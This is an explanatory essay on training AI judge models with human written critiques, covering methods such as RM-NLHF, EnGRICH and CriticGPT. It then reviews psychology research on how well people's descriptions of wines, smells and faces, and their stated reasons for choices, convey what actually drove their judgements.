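Human critiques are expensive, and only 36,255 of the 164,062 comparisons in the main training set had one. Another model, MetaRM, learned from those comparisons to predict the bonus, and its predictions were used for the rest. The researchers kept updating MetaRM as the judge's writing changed. In an earlier experiment without MetaRM, they gave the bonus only where a human critique existed, and the judge did worse than one trained with no bonus.

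In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained with the full method averaged 63.4% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% when trained on verdicts alone, a gain of about 1.9 percentage points. The paper reports 64.8% for the full method, but that average omits one benchmark that the verdict-only average includes.

The difference was larger when the researchers used each judge to train a chatbot. Four other models compared the two chatbots' answers. On average, they preferred the chatbot trained with the RM-NLHF judge 52.3% of the time and the other 39.4% of the time, and the rest were ties. The RM-NLHF chatbot's answers were also shorter, so the graders were not simply rewarding length.

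### From critiques to checklists

RM-NLHF reduces each human critique to a single yes-or-no bonus. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes keeping more of the detail. Its method uses human critiques from 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons to write checklists for those comparisons and for 48,000 others that have only a preference label.

A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each of the 12,000 human critiques into a checklist of points that a good critique of that pair of responses should make. One point might be that response B gets a multiplication wrong. A smaller model, the checklist writer, then learns to produce such checklists from only the question and the two responses. It can therefore write a checklist of one to five points for any new pair, without a human critique or the preference label.

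Another model, the verifier, compares the judge's critique with the checklist. It marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, where "incorrect" means that the critique contradicts the point. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches four of five points and omits the fifth scores 8/9, or 0.89. If it contradicts the fifth, it scores 8/10, or 0.80. The reward is 1 + λq for a correct verdict, with λ set to 0.5, and 0 for a wrong one.

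The checklist also helps when all eight of the judge's assessments of a pair choose the wrong response. These assessments all earn the same reward, so they provide no training signal. The judge then receives one of its failed critiques along with the marked checklist, and tries again without being told the right verdict. If the new attempt chooses correctly, it replaces the failed one.

EnGRICH improved accuracy on seven benchmarks for both of the models tested:

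| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Verdict-only reward | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF, rerun by Li and colleagues | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In this rerun, RM-NLHF barely differed from verdict-only training, which suggests that the benefit of rewarding resemblance to a human critique is small or depends on the setup. The rerun doesn't refute the original result, because it used fewer human critiques and different starting models. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the human critiques directly made it slightly worse than it was before training.

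In further experiments with Gemma3-12B, EnGRICH's gain depended on continuing to train the checklist writer on new pairs after it had learned from the human critiques. When Li and colleagues stopped training it at that point but still used checklists for all 60,000 pairs, average accuracy was 66.7%. When they used checklists only for the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, average accuracy was 67.4%, the same as with no checklists.

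For the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, this further training used preference labels. The checklist writer received a higher reward when its checklist scored critiques that reached the right verdict above those that reached the wrong one. This partly brings back the original problem, because a checklist of irrelevant points could still be rewarded if those points happened to go with the right verdicts. The human critiques still helped, since both accuracy and checklist quality improved as the number of critiques rose from 0 to 12,000 with the same 60,000 preference labels.

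The judge's critiques also became more like the human ones. By a measure like the one Wang and colleagues used, 17.1% of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, compared with 25.8% without the checklist score in the reward. Even the full method scored only 19.4 out of 100 on a stricter measure, which compared every individual claim in the judge's and annotator's critiques on pairs where all the judges had chosen correctly. Judges and annotators often gave different reasons for the same choice, and the measure doesn't show whose reasons were better.

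### Can mistaken critiques still improve a judge?

Both methods treat the human critique as the standard. In the French Revolution example, the judge would earn the bonus for calling the second answer inaccurate, although blaming the king's weakness is arguably an oversimplification, not an error. The improved benchmark scores do not prove that the human critiques were correct, because the scores could improve even if many of the critiques were wrong.

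Suppose annotators name the real fault in 70 of 100 similar pairs and wrongly complain about length in the other 30. A judge can't predict which pairs will get the mistaken complaint. It earns the bonus 70 times if it always names the real fault, but only 30 times if it always complains about length. It therefore learns to name the real fault and becomes more reliable than the annotators who trained it.

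Mistakes do more harm when they follow a pattern. If annotators wrongly blame length mainly when judging long medical answers, which they may find hard to check, the judge can learn to wrongly criticize length in those cases. If medical answers make up 2% of a benchmark, these errors would hardly change its average score. The improvement in scores is therefore evidence that the critiques were useful on average, but not that any particular critique was right or that the critiques were reliable on every kind of question.

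Most of these benchmarks also test only the judge's verdicts, and many use human preferences to determine the right verdict. If annotators and benchmark raters share a bias, a judge that learns it will score better. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their score, which measures how well a critique fits the checklist. They note that neither the checklist nor the verifier is guaranteed to reflect human judgement on unfamiliar material.

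A better test of a critique is whether it helps someone fix an answer whose correctness can be checked. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro edit answers, changing only what the judge's critique called for. On a coding benchmark, 82.3% of the edited programs passed their tests when the critiques came from the verdict-only judge, and 87.2% passed when they came from the RM-NLHF judge. On mathematics problems, the figures were 67.0% and 68.4%. Both judges critiqued the same selected answers, so the difference came from the critiques. This result supports the human critiques more directly than the benchmark verdicts do, because program tests and mathematical answers don't depend on an annotator's opinion.

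The wording of the critiques is weaker evidence. The RM-NLHF judge used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, while the verdict-only judge used "comprehensive" and "clear" more often. Wang and colleagues interpret this as more precise diagnosis. It may also mean that the judge had learned the annotators' severity, since "unusable" sounds specific but doesn't identify what is wrong with a response.

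Collecting human critiques may become less important as models improve. The main argument for collecting them is that GPT-5-mini did poorly without one to compare with, and much stronger models are now available. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models might do the comparison internally, and that human critiques may prove unnecessary.

### Helping people find faults

Two OpenAI studies tested whether a model's critiques can improve people's judgement, the reverse of the methods above. Both used models that are now far out of date, but they measured how many faults people miss when they work alone, which has not changed much.

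Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, studied summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The raters were contractors fluent in English and paid by the hour. They needed no special knowledge of the subject, but they had experience with the task, and OpenAI checked the quality of their work. Each rater wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others first saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

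The researchers had asked other contractors to write some of the summaries to be misleading, each with a serious fault that would be hard to spot, and to record what the fault was. The researchers could then check whether raters found these planted faults. Raters working alone found the fault 27% of the time, and those who saw the model's critiques found it 45% of the time.

Raters also missed ordinary faults in summaries written by the model. Working alone, they criticised 54% of these summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they criticised 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. The absence of criticism from a rater is therefore weak evidence that an output is good.

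The model's critiques helped raters find more faults in misleading summaries without making the raters' own critiques noticeably less accurate. The researchers asked the writer of each misleading summary to judge the other raters' critiques. The writers considered 73% valid when the rater had worked alone and 71% when the rater had the model's help. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with that help.

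The 73% is also one of the few direct estimates of how often people's own critiques of a model-style task are right. When experienced contractors worked alone, the person whose work was criticized rejected their critique about a quarter of the time. Those people were not neutral, and some may have rejected fair complaints. People also disagree about what makes a good critique. When contractors ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed only about 75% of the time, no more than when they ranked the summaries themselves.

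The study also found a gap between how well models detect faults and how well they explain them. Saunders and colleagues had a model choose the better of two summaries in two ways. In one, it estimated how likely each summary was to contain a fault. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, and people judged how serious the criticisms were. The first way picked better summaries, which suggests that the model could sometimes tell that a summary was worse without being able to explain why. The gap did not shrink in larger models. On addition and reading comprehension questions, however, the written critiques worked better.

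### Finding bugs and inventing them

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their reviewers had much more relevant expertise. They came from the pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and took about 50 minutes to review each program. They could also run the code and look things up.

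Other contractors had inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They had to choose bugs that a model critic missed at least once in three tries, which made the test harder for models. Even so, both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the bugs than the human reviewers.

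The researchers read the human reviews to find out why people missed bugs. The main reason was that they made fewer comments. The next was missing knowledge, for example of a particular software library, and the last was that some bugs were hard to find. People with general Python experience were not experts on every program. An ordinary user reviewing code would have the same gaps in knowledge and many more.

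The models' critiques contained many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the human ones, although CriticGPT's had fewer than ChatGPT's. A critic that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments. They wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone.

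McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Other contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The contractors may also have accepted some false criticisms. Still, the original raters had apparently overlooked serious faults in many of these answers.

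Convincing but false critiques are a particular risk for untrained raters. The experienced contractors could delete an imaginary bug because they could read the code. A rater who can't read it has no good way to tell a real bug from an imaginary one, and may copy both into their own comment. Saunders and colleagues found that raters edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they adopted. If developers treat such comments as human feedback and train a judge to agree with them, the judge will partly be learning to agree with the model that wrote the critiques, including its mistakes.

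## Can others identify a thing from an untrained person's description?

Every method of training on comments assumes that a comment carries information about the output it describes. Psychologists and wine researchers have tested this assumption on wines and faces by asking people to identify the one that a description refers to. Their results appear below as k, the share of descriptions that identify their object, corrected for lucky guesses.

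### Matching wines to descriptions

*Debunking Critics' Wine Words* (Weil, 2007) tested whether ordinary drinkers can use a critic's description. Each drinker tried to pick the odd one out of three glasses, two of which held the same wine. The drinker also tried to match the two wines to descriptions written by a single critic. The more than 200 observations covered wines from Bordeaux, Burgundy, the Rhône, Spain, Germany and Australia. Of the drinkers who could pick the odd glass, 51% matched the descriptions correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so k is (0.51 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.02.

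The drinkers may have done poorly at matching the critics' descriptions because many of them couldn't taste a difference between the wines. Someone who tastes no difference still picks the odd glass one time in three. Weil found that men did slightly better than this and women did not, so many of the drinkers who passed were probably lucky. Suppose 40 drinkers in 100 pick the odd glass. By the usual correction, about 10 of them taste a difference and the other 30 guess right. With perfect descriptions, all 10 would match correctly and so would half of the 30, by chance, for a score of 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. If 80 drinkers had got that far, the 95% interval around a score of 51% would run from about 40% to 62%, which nearly reaches the score expected with perfect descriptions. A result like Weil's therefore can't show that the descriptions were useless to everyone. It does suggest that they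 were of little use to these drinkers, which is what someone reading a shop label wants to know.

The linguist Adrienne Lehrer had reached a result similar to Weil's, with a different design, in her 1983 book *Wine and Conversation*. She had drinkers describe wines in their own words while others tried to match the descriptions to the wines. Winefriend's *Talking about wine*, a blog post that appears to summarise her work, reports that knowing more about wine did not necessarily make people better at communicating about it, although professionals did better with a wine they had studied in depth. People also did better if they could mention colour and appearance. The post adds that "dry" and "sweet" have no agreed scale. Two people can taste the same thing in a wine and call it by opposite names, and a reader can't correct for this without knowing what each of them usually drinks.

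In 1984 Harry Lawless compared experts' and ordinary consumers' descriptions of white wine and found that most of the experts' terms appeared only once. *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal* (Croijmans and Majid, 2016) lists Lawless among the researchers who found that people matched experts' descriptions to the right wine more often than novices' descriptions. These findings are compatible because descriptions can be informative even when they share few words. If one expert writes "gooseberry" and another writes "cut grass", a reader who knows that sauvignon blanc often smells of both could match either description to the wine.

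Two later studies seem to conflict. In Solomon (1990), experts and novices tried to match wines to descriptions that other experts and novices had written. Novices did no better than chance with experts' descriptions, but experts did better. Gawel (1997) used a similar design, and both groups of readers beat chance with experts' descriptions. Croijmans, Hendrickx and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the language of wine experts*, call this a contradiction because they describe one of Gawel's groups as "novices".

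But these "novices" were experienced wine tasters who lacked formal training. Gawel complained that researchers confuse training with experience, as Royet, Plailly and colleagues (2013) recount in *The impact of expertise in olfaction*. A taster can gain experience through years of exposure and conversation without any instruction. His untrained tasters knew wine, so their success is weak evidence about casual drinkers. The two studies may not conflict if the results depend on what the reader already knows. A description that mentions tannins will not help someone who has never learned what tannins taste like.

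### Why the wine results differ

The choice of wines matters as well as the choice of people. Croijmans and colleagues took 73,329 short reviews by 13 critics, trained a computer program on the reviews of 12 of them, and had it predict the colour and grape of the wines the thirteenth had reviewed. They repeated this until each critic had been the one left out. They deleted the words "red", "white" and "rosé" from the reviews, but the program still predicted colour with high accuracy, and it also did well at choosing among 30 grape varieties. Critics evidently share enough vocabulary that a reader who has learned it from some of them can apply it to another's reviews.

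This test was easier than Weil's in one respect, since telling a red from a white takes far less descriptive detail than telling apart two similar reds. The critics tasted without knowing the producer or price, but they might have known the grape or region, which would also have helped. A critic who knows the wine is pinot noir may write "cherry" because reviews of pinot noir usually mention it. The review could then identify the wine correctly without describing anything the critic tasted.

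The number of candidates also affects the task's difficulty in a way that k does not correct for. Ten wines are more likely than two to include one very similar to the correct wine, which makes the task harder even for someone who isn't guessing.

An ordinary user's comment is most like a novice's description, which readers matched less often than an expert's. A capable language model reading the comment may resemble an expert reader, because it was trained on writing by all sorts of people. It may guess what a user means by "clunky", but it can't recover a fault the user never mentioned.

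### What untrained people say about smells

Smell is an extreme case of knowing something without having words for it. English has few words for smells, so speakers usually name a source ("like banana") or borrow from another sense ("green"). Croijmans and Majid note that most people can correctly name only about half of a set of everyday smells such as cinnamon and peanut butter. According to estimates collected by Royet and colleagues, people can identify between 6 and 22 smells when first tested, and more with practice. Biology can't fully explain this difficulty, because the Jahai, hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula, have dedicated words for kinds of smell and name smells as easily as colours.

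*Hedonic appreciation and verbal description of pleasant and unpleasant odors* (Sezille, Fournel and colleagues, 2014) compared 16 untrained people with 16 trainee cooks, 16 perfumers and 16 flavorists, who design flavourings. Everyone sniffed the same 20 substances, rated each for intensity and pleasantness from 1 to 9, and then described it as precisely as they could.

The untrained people and the perfumers gave almost identical pleasantness ratings. For the ten less pleasant smells, the untrained people's average was 3.63 and the perfumers' was 3.62; for the ten more pleasant ones, the averages were 5.58 and 5.45. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they would have had little reason to prefer the perfumers. The groups' descriptions differed much more. Perfumers and flavorists named more sources, more qualities such as "woody", and more chemicals, while untrained people more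 often wrote that a smell was unpleasant.

A word like "unpleasant" can be accurate but help a reader little in identifying a substance. Suppose the reader has to identify one of these 20 substances and knows only that it is one of the ten unpleasant ones. The reader will guess correctly one time in ten instead of one time in 20, so k = (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.05. The word carries one bit of information, the same as a thumbs-down. A description like "woody, like cloves" might leave only one or two candidates.

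This difference is easy to exaggerate, though. Sezille and colleagues scored each negative word as −1 and each positive word as +1, and the average across all four groups was only −0.033 for unpleasant smells. Unless positive and negative words largely cancelled out, both were rare. They also asked people to rate each smell's pleasantness just before describing it, which may have made people think about pleasantness.

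Croijmans and Majid found the same modest tendency in the Netherlands among 22 wine experts, 20 coffee experts and 21 novices, who all drank at least a glass of wine and a cup of coffee a week. Everyone described five red wines, five coffees, ten everyday smells and some simple tastes. Novices used more evaluative words, such as "nice", and experts used more words that name a flavour's source when describing the drink they specialised in, but all three groups relied mainly on source words. Wine experts said the most about the wines, but the three groups described the coffees at similar length.

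### Agreeing without telling things apart

The coffee descriptions show that people can use the same words without conveying much about what they are describing. Novices and wine experts called most of the coffees bitter or sour, and their words barely distinguished one coffee from another. Coffee experts gave each coffee its own profile. For instance, they described a Brazilian coffee as sweet, balanced and chocolatey, which resembled the notes of an independent expert who knew which coffee it was.

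Croijmans and Majid measured agreement with Simpson's index, which is roughly the chance that two words picked at random from a group's descriptions of a drink are the same. For the flavour of coffee, it was 0.025 among novices, 0.025 among wine experts and 0.012 among coffee experts. The coffee experts agreed least, but their descriptions would have been the most help to someone looking for the right cup. A developer who kept only the comments on which several raters agreed could likewise discard the most helpful ones and keep many copies of "too long".

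Wine experts described coffee much as novices did, despite years of practice at describing flavours. Neither expert group was better than the novices at naming everyday smells. Even on wine, the wine experts' advantage was small. Two of them began describing a wine's smell with the same word about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for novices, and the difference disappeared when the researchers counted every word.

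Experts probably learn, in part, how to put differences into words, since their sense of smell is not clearly better than that of novices. According to Royet and colleagues, wine experts detect faint smells no better than novices do, and perfumers, like untrained people, can pick out only three or four components of a complex mixture. Several studies found that experts were better at telling wines or beers apart, so the evidence is mixed. If comments on text work the same way, someone who writes excellent comments on code may be no better than anyone else at explaining what is wrong with a poem.

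### Describing a face

Faces are a fairer test of ordinary people than wine, because people look at faces daily and know the words for their parts. Tyler, Towler and colleagues (2022), in *Let's talk about faces*, began by seating 102 psychology students in pairs, with a screen between them. Each student saw one photograph, and the pair had to decide by talking whether their photographs showed the same person. They were right 72.5% of the time (k = 0.45). When the students worked alone and could see both photographs, they were right 81.3% of the time (k = 0.63), so much of the difficulty came from the faces rather than the descriptions.

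Talking made no difference when the photographs showed the same person. The students recognised 87.1% of these pairs by talking and 85.7% by looking. When the photographs showed different people, they said so only 57.8% of the time by talking, compared with 77.0% by looking. Tyler and colleagues suggest that when one student described a feature, the other was inclined to agree that their own photograph had it too. "Fairly thick eyebrows" fits many faces, just as a comment like "a bit vague in places" fits many answers. A reader who looks for the vague places will probably find some.

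The second experiment was closer to written feedback because the describer and the reader never spoke. Thirty-six people each wrote descriptions of ten young white men, with each man's photograph in view. The researchers asked them to include enough detail for someone else to identify him, and offered vouchers for the descriptions that worked best. Twenty of the describers had average ability to recognise faces, and the other 16 were "super-recognisers", people with exceptional ability.

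The researchers then gave the descriptions to 410 readers, either Mechanical Turk workers in the United States or students in Australia. For each description, the reader had to find the man among four faces. The other three were of similar age and build and shared at least two of his facial features, such as hair colour. The man's photograph in the line-up was different from the one the describer had seen.

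Readers chose correctly 62.0% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, so k is 0.49. For the average describers alone, accuracy was 59.6% and k was 0.46. In effect, after correcting for guessing, nearly half of the descriptions by people with no special talent identified the right man. That is a respectable result, but the describers had the photograph in front of them, plenty of time and the chance of a prize.

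### Good and bad descriptions

Some descriptions worked much better than others. In a third experiment, Tyler and colleagues took the three best and three worst descriptions of each man, judged by how often earlier readers had succeeded with them, and gave them to 62 new readers. The new readers were right 91.1% of the time with the best descriptions and 42.7% of the time with the worst. Because these readers had not taken part before, luck in the earlier experiment can't explain the difference.

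| Test | Candidates | Accuracy | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil: critics' descriptions of wine, amateur readers | 2 | 51% | 0.02 |
| Tyler and colleagues: average describers of faces | 4 | 59.6% | 0.46 |
| The same, super-recognisers as describers | 4 | 65.0% | 0.53 |
| The same, worst descriptions | 4 | 42.7% | 0.24 |
| The same, best descriptions | 4 | 91.1% | 0.88 |

It is hard to say why some descriptions worked better than others. In the conversations, students mentioned about six features per face, most often the eyebrows, but neither the number nor the choice of features reliably predicted success. Adding overall impressions, such as a resemblance to a celebrity, made no difference either. The super-recognisers' written descriptions covered much the same features as everyone else's.

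Part of the reason may be that the describers never saw the other three faces, so they had to guess which details would distinguish the target. Even an accurate detail like "brown hair" doesn't help if all four men have it. A rater who compares two answers side by side should find it easier to pick out a real difference than a user complaining about a single answer.

Tyler and colleagues found that people who described one face well did not reliably describe the others well. Describers' consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.134, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. For readers in the same experiment, it was 0.621. The low figure may partly reflect noise, because some descriptions had only about ten readers. But if it is roughly right, a developer could tell little about the quality of a person's next comment from their last one, and would do better to check each comment.

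Two earlier studies of faces produced much worse results. Tyler and colleagues report that readers in Fallshore and Schooler (1995) chose the correct face from five 27% of the time (k about 0.09). In Kramer and Gous (2020), people described a face aloud to a partner, who looked for it among ten. When the line-up contained a different photograph of the person, partners were correct 23% of the time (k = 0.14). The describers were looking at the face while they described it, so poor memory can't explain the low score.

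The photographs may explain some of the gap. Tyler and colleagues used studio portraits, taken from the front within minutes of each other, and warn that people's appearance varies far more in real life. Their line-ups were also shorter. Whatever the cause, 0.46 is closer to what people achieve under good conditions than to what one should expect generally.

### Descriptions from memory

Witnesses to a crime who describe a person from memory usually give the person's sex, age, height, build, race, hair colour and clothing. They rarely say much about the face, so their descriptions often fit many people.

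Handler and Frühholz (2021), in *Eyewitness Memory for Person Identification*, tested how accurate such details are. In Swiss classrooms, a man handed out sheets of paper to 86 people, mostly school or university students but including 18 police trainees. When they turned the sheets over, they learned that they had to remember him, and five seconds later he left. At the end of the lesson, they filled in a questionnaire adapted from one the Zurich police use.

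Only 44 of the 86 participants gave the right hair colour, while 31 gave a wrong one and 11 could not recall it. For eye colour, 20 were right, 40 could not recall it, and 26 were wrong even though the researchers accepted partly correct answers such as "blue-green" for blue. A third of the group misjudged height by more than 5 cm. Participants were better at estimating age, guessing about two years too young on average, and only 14 were off by more than five years.

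The questionnaire let people say they did not recall. Without that option, some of the 40 would presumably have guessed an eye colour. Developers don't always give raters such an option. In Scheurer and colleagues' summary experiment, annotators had to name a shortcoming in every summary, however good it was.

Studies of real crimes have found witnesses to be fairly precise, but Handler and Frühholz give two reasons to distrust these findings. Nobody knows for certain who committed the crime, so the person in the police file may not be the person the witness saw. And researchers can score only the details that the police recorded. Staged encounters avoid both problems because the researchers know what the person the witnesses saw looked like.

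### Do people who recognise well also describe well?

Meissner, Sporer and Susa (2008) pooled the research on whether a witness's description predicts success at identifying the culprit. A presentation on the National Academies website lists their result, a correlation of 0.14 between the accuracy of a description and correct identification (32 estimates, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.18). The relationship is real but very weak. If half of all witnesses identified the right person, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that about 57% of the witnesses in the more accurate half did so, compared with 43% in the less accurate half.

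Witnesses who gave more details, or more correct details, were no better at recognising the person. The correlations with identification were −0.04 and −0.02, both too close to zero to matter. Witnesses who gave more incorrect details were somewhat worse at recognising the person, with a correlation of −0.18.

In a second experiment, however, Handler and Frühholz found that participants who described a culprit in more detail were more successful at finding him afterwards. They had watched a staged crime on video, described the culprit and then searched for him in a collection of police-style photographs. One experiment can't outweigh the 33 estimates Meissner and colleagues pooled on the same point, but it may mean the relationship is stronger in long searches than in ordinary line-ups. Participants' confidence before the search was unrelated to how well they did.

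A common explanation is that describing a face and recognising it draw on different knowledge. People describe a face by naming its separate features, but they recognise it as a whole. Describing a face can also make it harder to recognise later, an effect called verbal overshadowing.

Tyler and colleagues tested whether people who are good with faces write better descriptions. Super-recognisers scored far above average on tests of face recognition, but their descriptions raised readers' accuracy only from 59.6% to 65.0%. In the experiment with conversations, how well a pair of students could match faces by eye did not predict how well they matched them by talking, although the test was too unreliable to rule out a link.

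Developers often select raters by their choices, as OpenAI partly did for InstructGPT. If judging text is like recognising faces, this screening finds people who choose well but does little to identify those who can explain their choices well. A developer who wants accurate comments would have to test the raters' comments too. Counting false statements might be more useful than counting the points a rater makes, which would be a poor test.

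### How commenting on text is different

A person commenting on a chatbot's answer has advantages that a witness or a wine drinker lacks. The answer stays on the screen, so memory hardly matters. It consists of words, so the commenter can quote the faulty phrase, whereas a wine drinker has to describe a smell. Whoever reads the comment can usually see the answer too and look at the exact place the commenter means.

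These advantages are greatest when the fault is in one place. If an answer is condescending or wanders from the point, the problem may not be in any single phrase, and the commenter has to find a word for an overall impression. "Too formal", like "dry" for a wine, has no agreed scale, so a student used to text messages and a lawyer used to contracts could use it for very different answers. Comments on tone and style may therefore have some of the same problems as descriptions of wine, even with the text in full view.

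Quoting also makes the identification test too easy. If only one answer contains the phrase "signed in 1921", a comment that calls the phrase wrong will identify that answer among any number of candidates, even if the date is correct. The test can expose errors in descriptions of faces, because a describer who gets a man's eye colour wrong may lead the reader to pick the wrong face.

The people who described faces needed only what they could see in the photograph. A commenter judging a date, a dosage or a line of code needs knowledge that isn't on the screen. For example, someone who doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't find out by reading the answer more carefully.

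## Do people know the reasons for their own judgements?

A rater who writes "I chose B because it is more accurate" claims that B is more accurate, which a reader can check against the text. The rater also makes a claim about themselves, that B's accuracy led to the choice. Every explanation of a preference includes this second kind of claim, unlike a description of a face.

Suppose a rater chooses answer B for its friendly tone but cites its accuracy as the reason, and B is in fact more accurate. The preference label and the description of B are both correct, but a judge trained on the explanation would wrongly predict that this rater would reject a friendly answer full of errors. The argument that explanations require almost no extra work from raters assumes that people who have made a choice already know what decided it. Psychologists have had reason to doubt this assumption since the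 1970s.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position. When then asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

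Another of their experiments is closer to feedback on text. They had 152 psychology students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read the whole scene. Others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a passage describing the baby, or without either. The students then rated the scene's emotional impact on a seven-point scale. Neither passage made a detectable difference, as the average ratings with and without it were less than 0.1 apart. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact.

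A rater who writes "the vivid example makes this answer more convincing" makes the same kind of claim. The example may well be vivid, but the rater has never seen the answer without it and can only guess how convincing that version would have been.

### Reasons drawn from common knowledge

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked for their reasons, they infer what would plausibly cause such a judgement, usually without noticing, rather than remember how they decided. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may be applying the general rule that people enjoy parties when they like the guests. The knit of a stocking seems like a reason to prefer it, but its position on a table does not.

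If this is right, an outsider who knows only the situation should be able to guess a person's reasons about as well as the person can report them. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application. Women read a long file on a candidate for crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the candidate had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or was someone the reader expected to meet. The readers judged the candidate on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each judgement. Other people, who never saw the file, predicted how such details would affect their own judgements.

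| Judgement of the candidate | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about what had shaped their view of the candidate's intelligence, but no better than chance about what had shaped their other judgements. Nisbett and Wilson argue that this is because most people share a correct theory of what makes someone seem intelligent, but not of what makes someone likeable. The outsiders held the same theories, so they were right and wrong about the same judgements.

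If raters use common knowledge to explain their choices in written feedback, a developer could get equally good explanations from someone who never made the choice, or from a language model that had only seen the two answers and the label. The raters' mistakes would also tend to match, because they all draw on the same plausible reasons. Several raters could agree that an answer won because it was "clearer" when they had actually chosen it because of its position on the screen.

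### When people do know

In 1978, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated this argument in a form that no evidence could refute, and had defined causes so that people could never know them. They also criticised the statistics behind several of the experiments. When they reanalysed the job application study, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They suggested that researchers study when people have such access rather than whether they have it.

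The correlations in the table are less reliable than they look. Each compares average effects for five details, so it is calculated from only five pairs of numbers. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.14 is about −0.85 to 0.91, and even for the 0.94 correlation for intelligence it is about 0.34 to nearly 1. Some individual readers may also have known exactly what had swayed them, which the averages would not show.

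Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had deliberately chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better at predicting the effects than the participants were at reporting them. They also conceded that some people may have denied the influence of position because admitting it would have sounded silly, and that a hidden influence may be only part of the cause, so that the reason a person gives is also true.

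*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that researchers have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. On this view, a shopper who says "I was comparing how sheer they were" may be describing her thoughts accurately, even if an item's position swayed her choice. This is a fair defence of the shopper's honesty, but a developer needs to know what swayed the choice, because the same factor will sway later ones.

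The best modern evidence that people do know the reasons for their judgements comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants recruited online in the United States made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and traffic noise. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, whereas a group of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44. In a third study, which used films, the average correlation was 0.57.

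For each person, the researchers also paid an observer to work out the weights from that person's choices. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The choosers evidently knew something about their own choices that the observers could not infer, which Nisbett and Wilson had denied.

Some of this accuracy came from the set-up. Around half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute and only had to remember which one, though the average correlation was still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. A more important difference from feedback on text is that the researchers supplied the nine attributes and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. A rater comparing two chatbot answers has no such list, and may be influenced by something they never think of, such as the order of the answers.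 A list of nine sensible attributes would not have included that either.

Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested influences of this less obvious kind in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* They gave 727 people tasks that produce 11 well-known biases, such as the halo effect, in which liking someone improves one's opinion of their other qualities. They then asked participants whether and how each bias had affected them. The correlations between the answers and the real effects were between 0.3 and 0.45. People therefore have some awareness even of biases, and some individuals were almost perfectly aware, but a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation.

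In both of these studies, people rated possible influences that the researchers had named. *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* instead examined the reasons people gave in their own words for choosing between lotteries. A language model sorted the reasons into types, and the reasons fitted the person's choice in 95% of trials. This shows that a model can read such explanations reliably. It is weaker evidence that the explanations were true, because a reason made up after the choice would also fit it.

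Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the causes of their judgements accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and few other plausible causes compete with it. They expected poor reports when the cause is the order in which things appear, a contrast with whatever came just before, or the absence of something. All three are common in comparisons of model outputs. For example, a rater may find an answer thorough only because the other is thin, or may be dissatisfied because an answer lacks a warning but blame something the answer contains.

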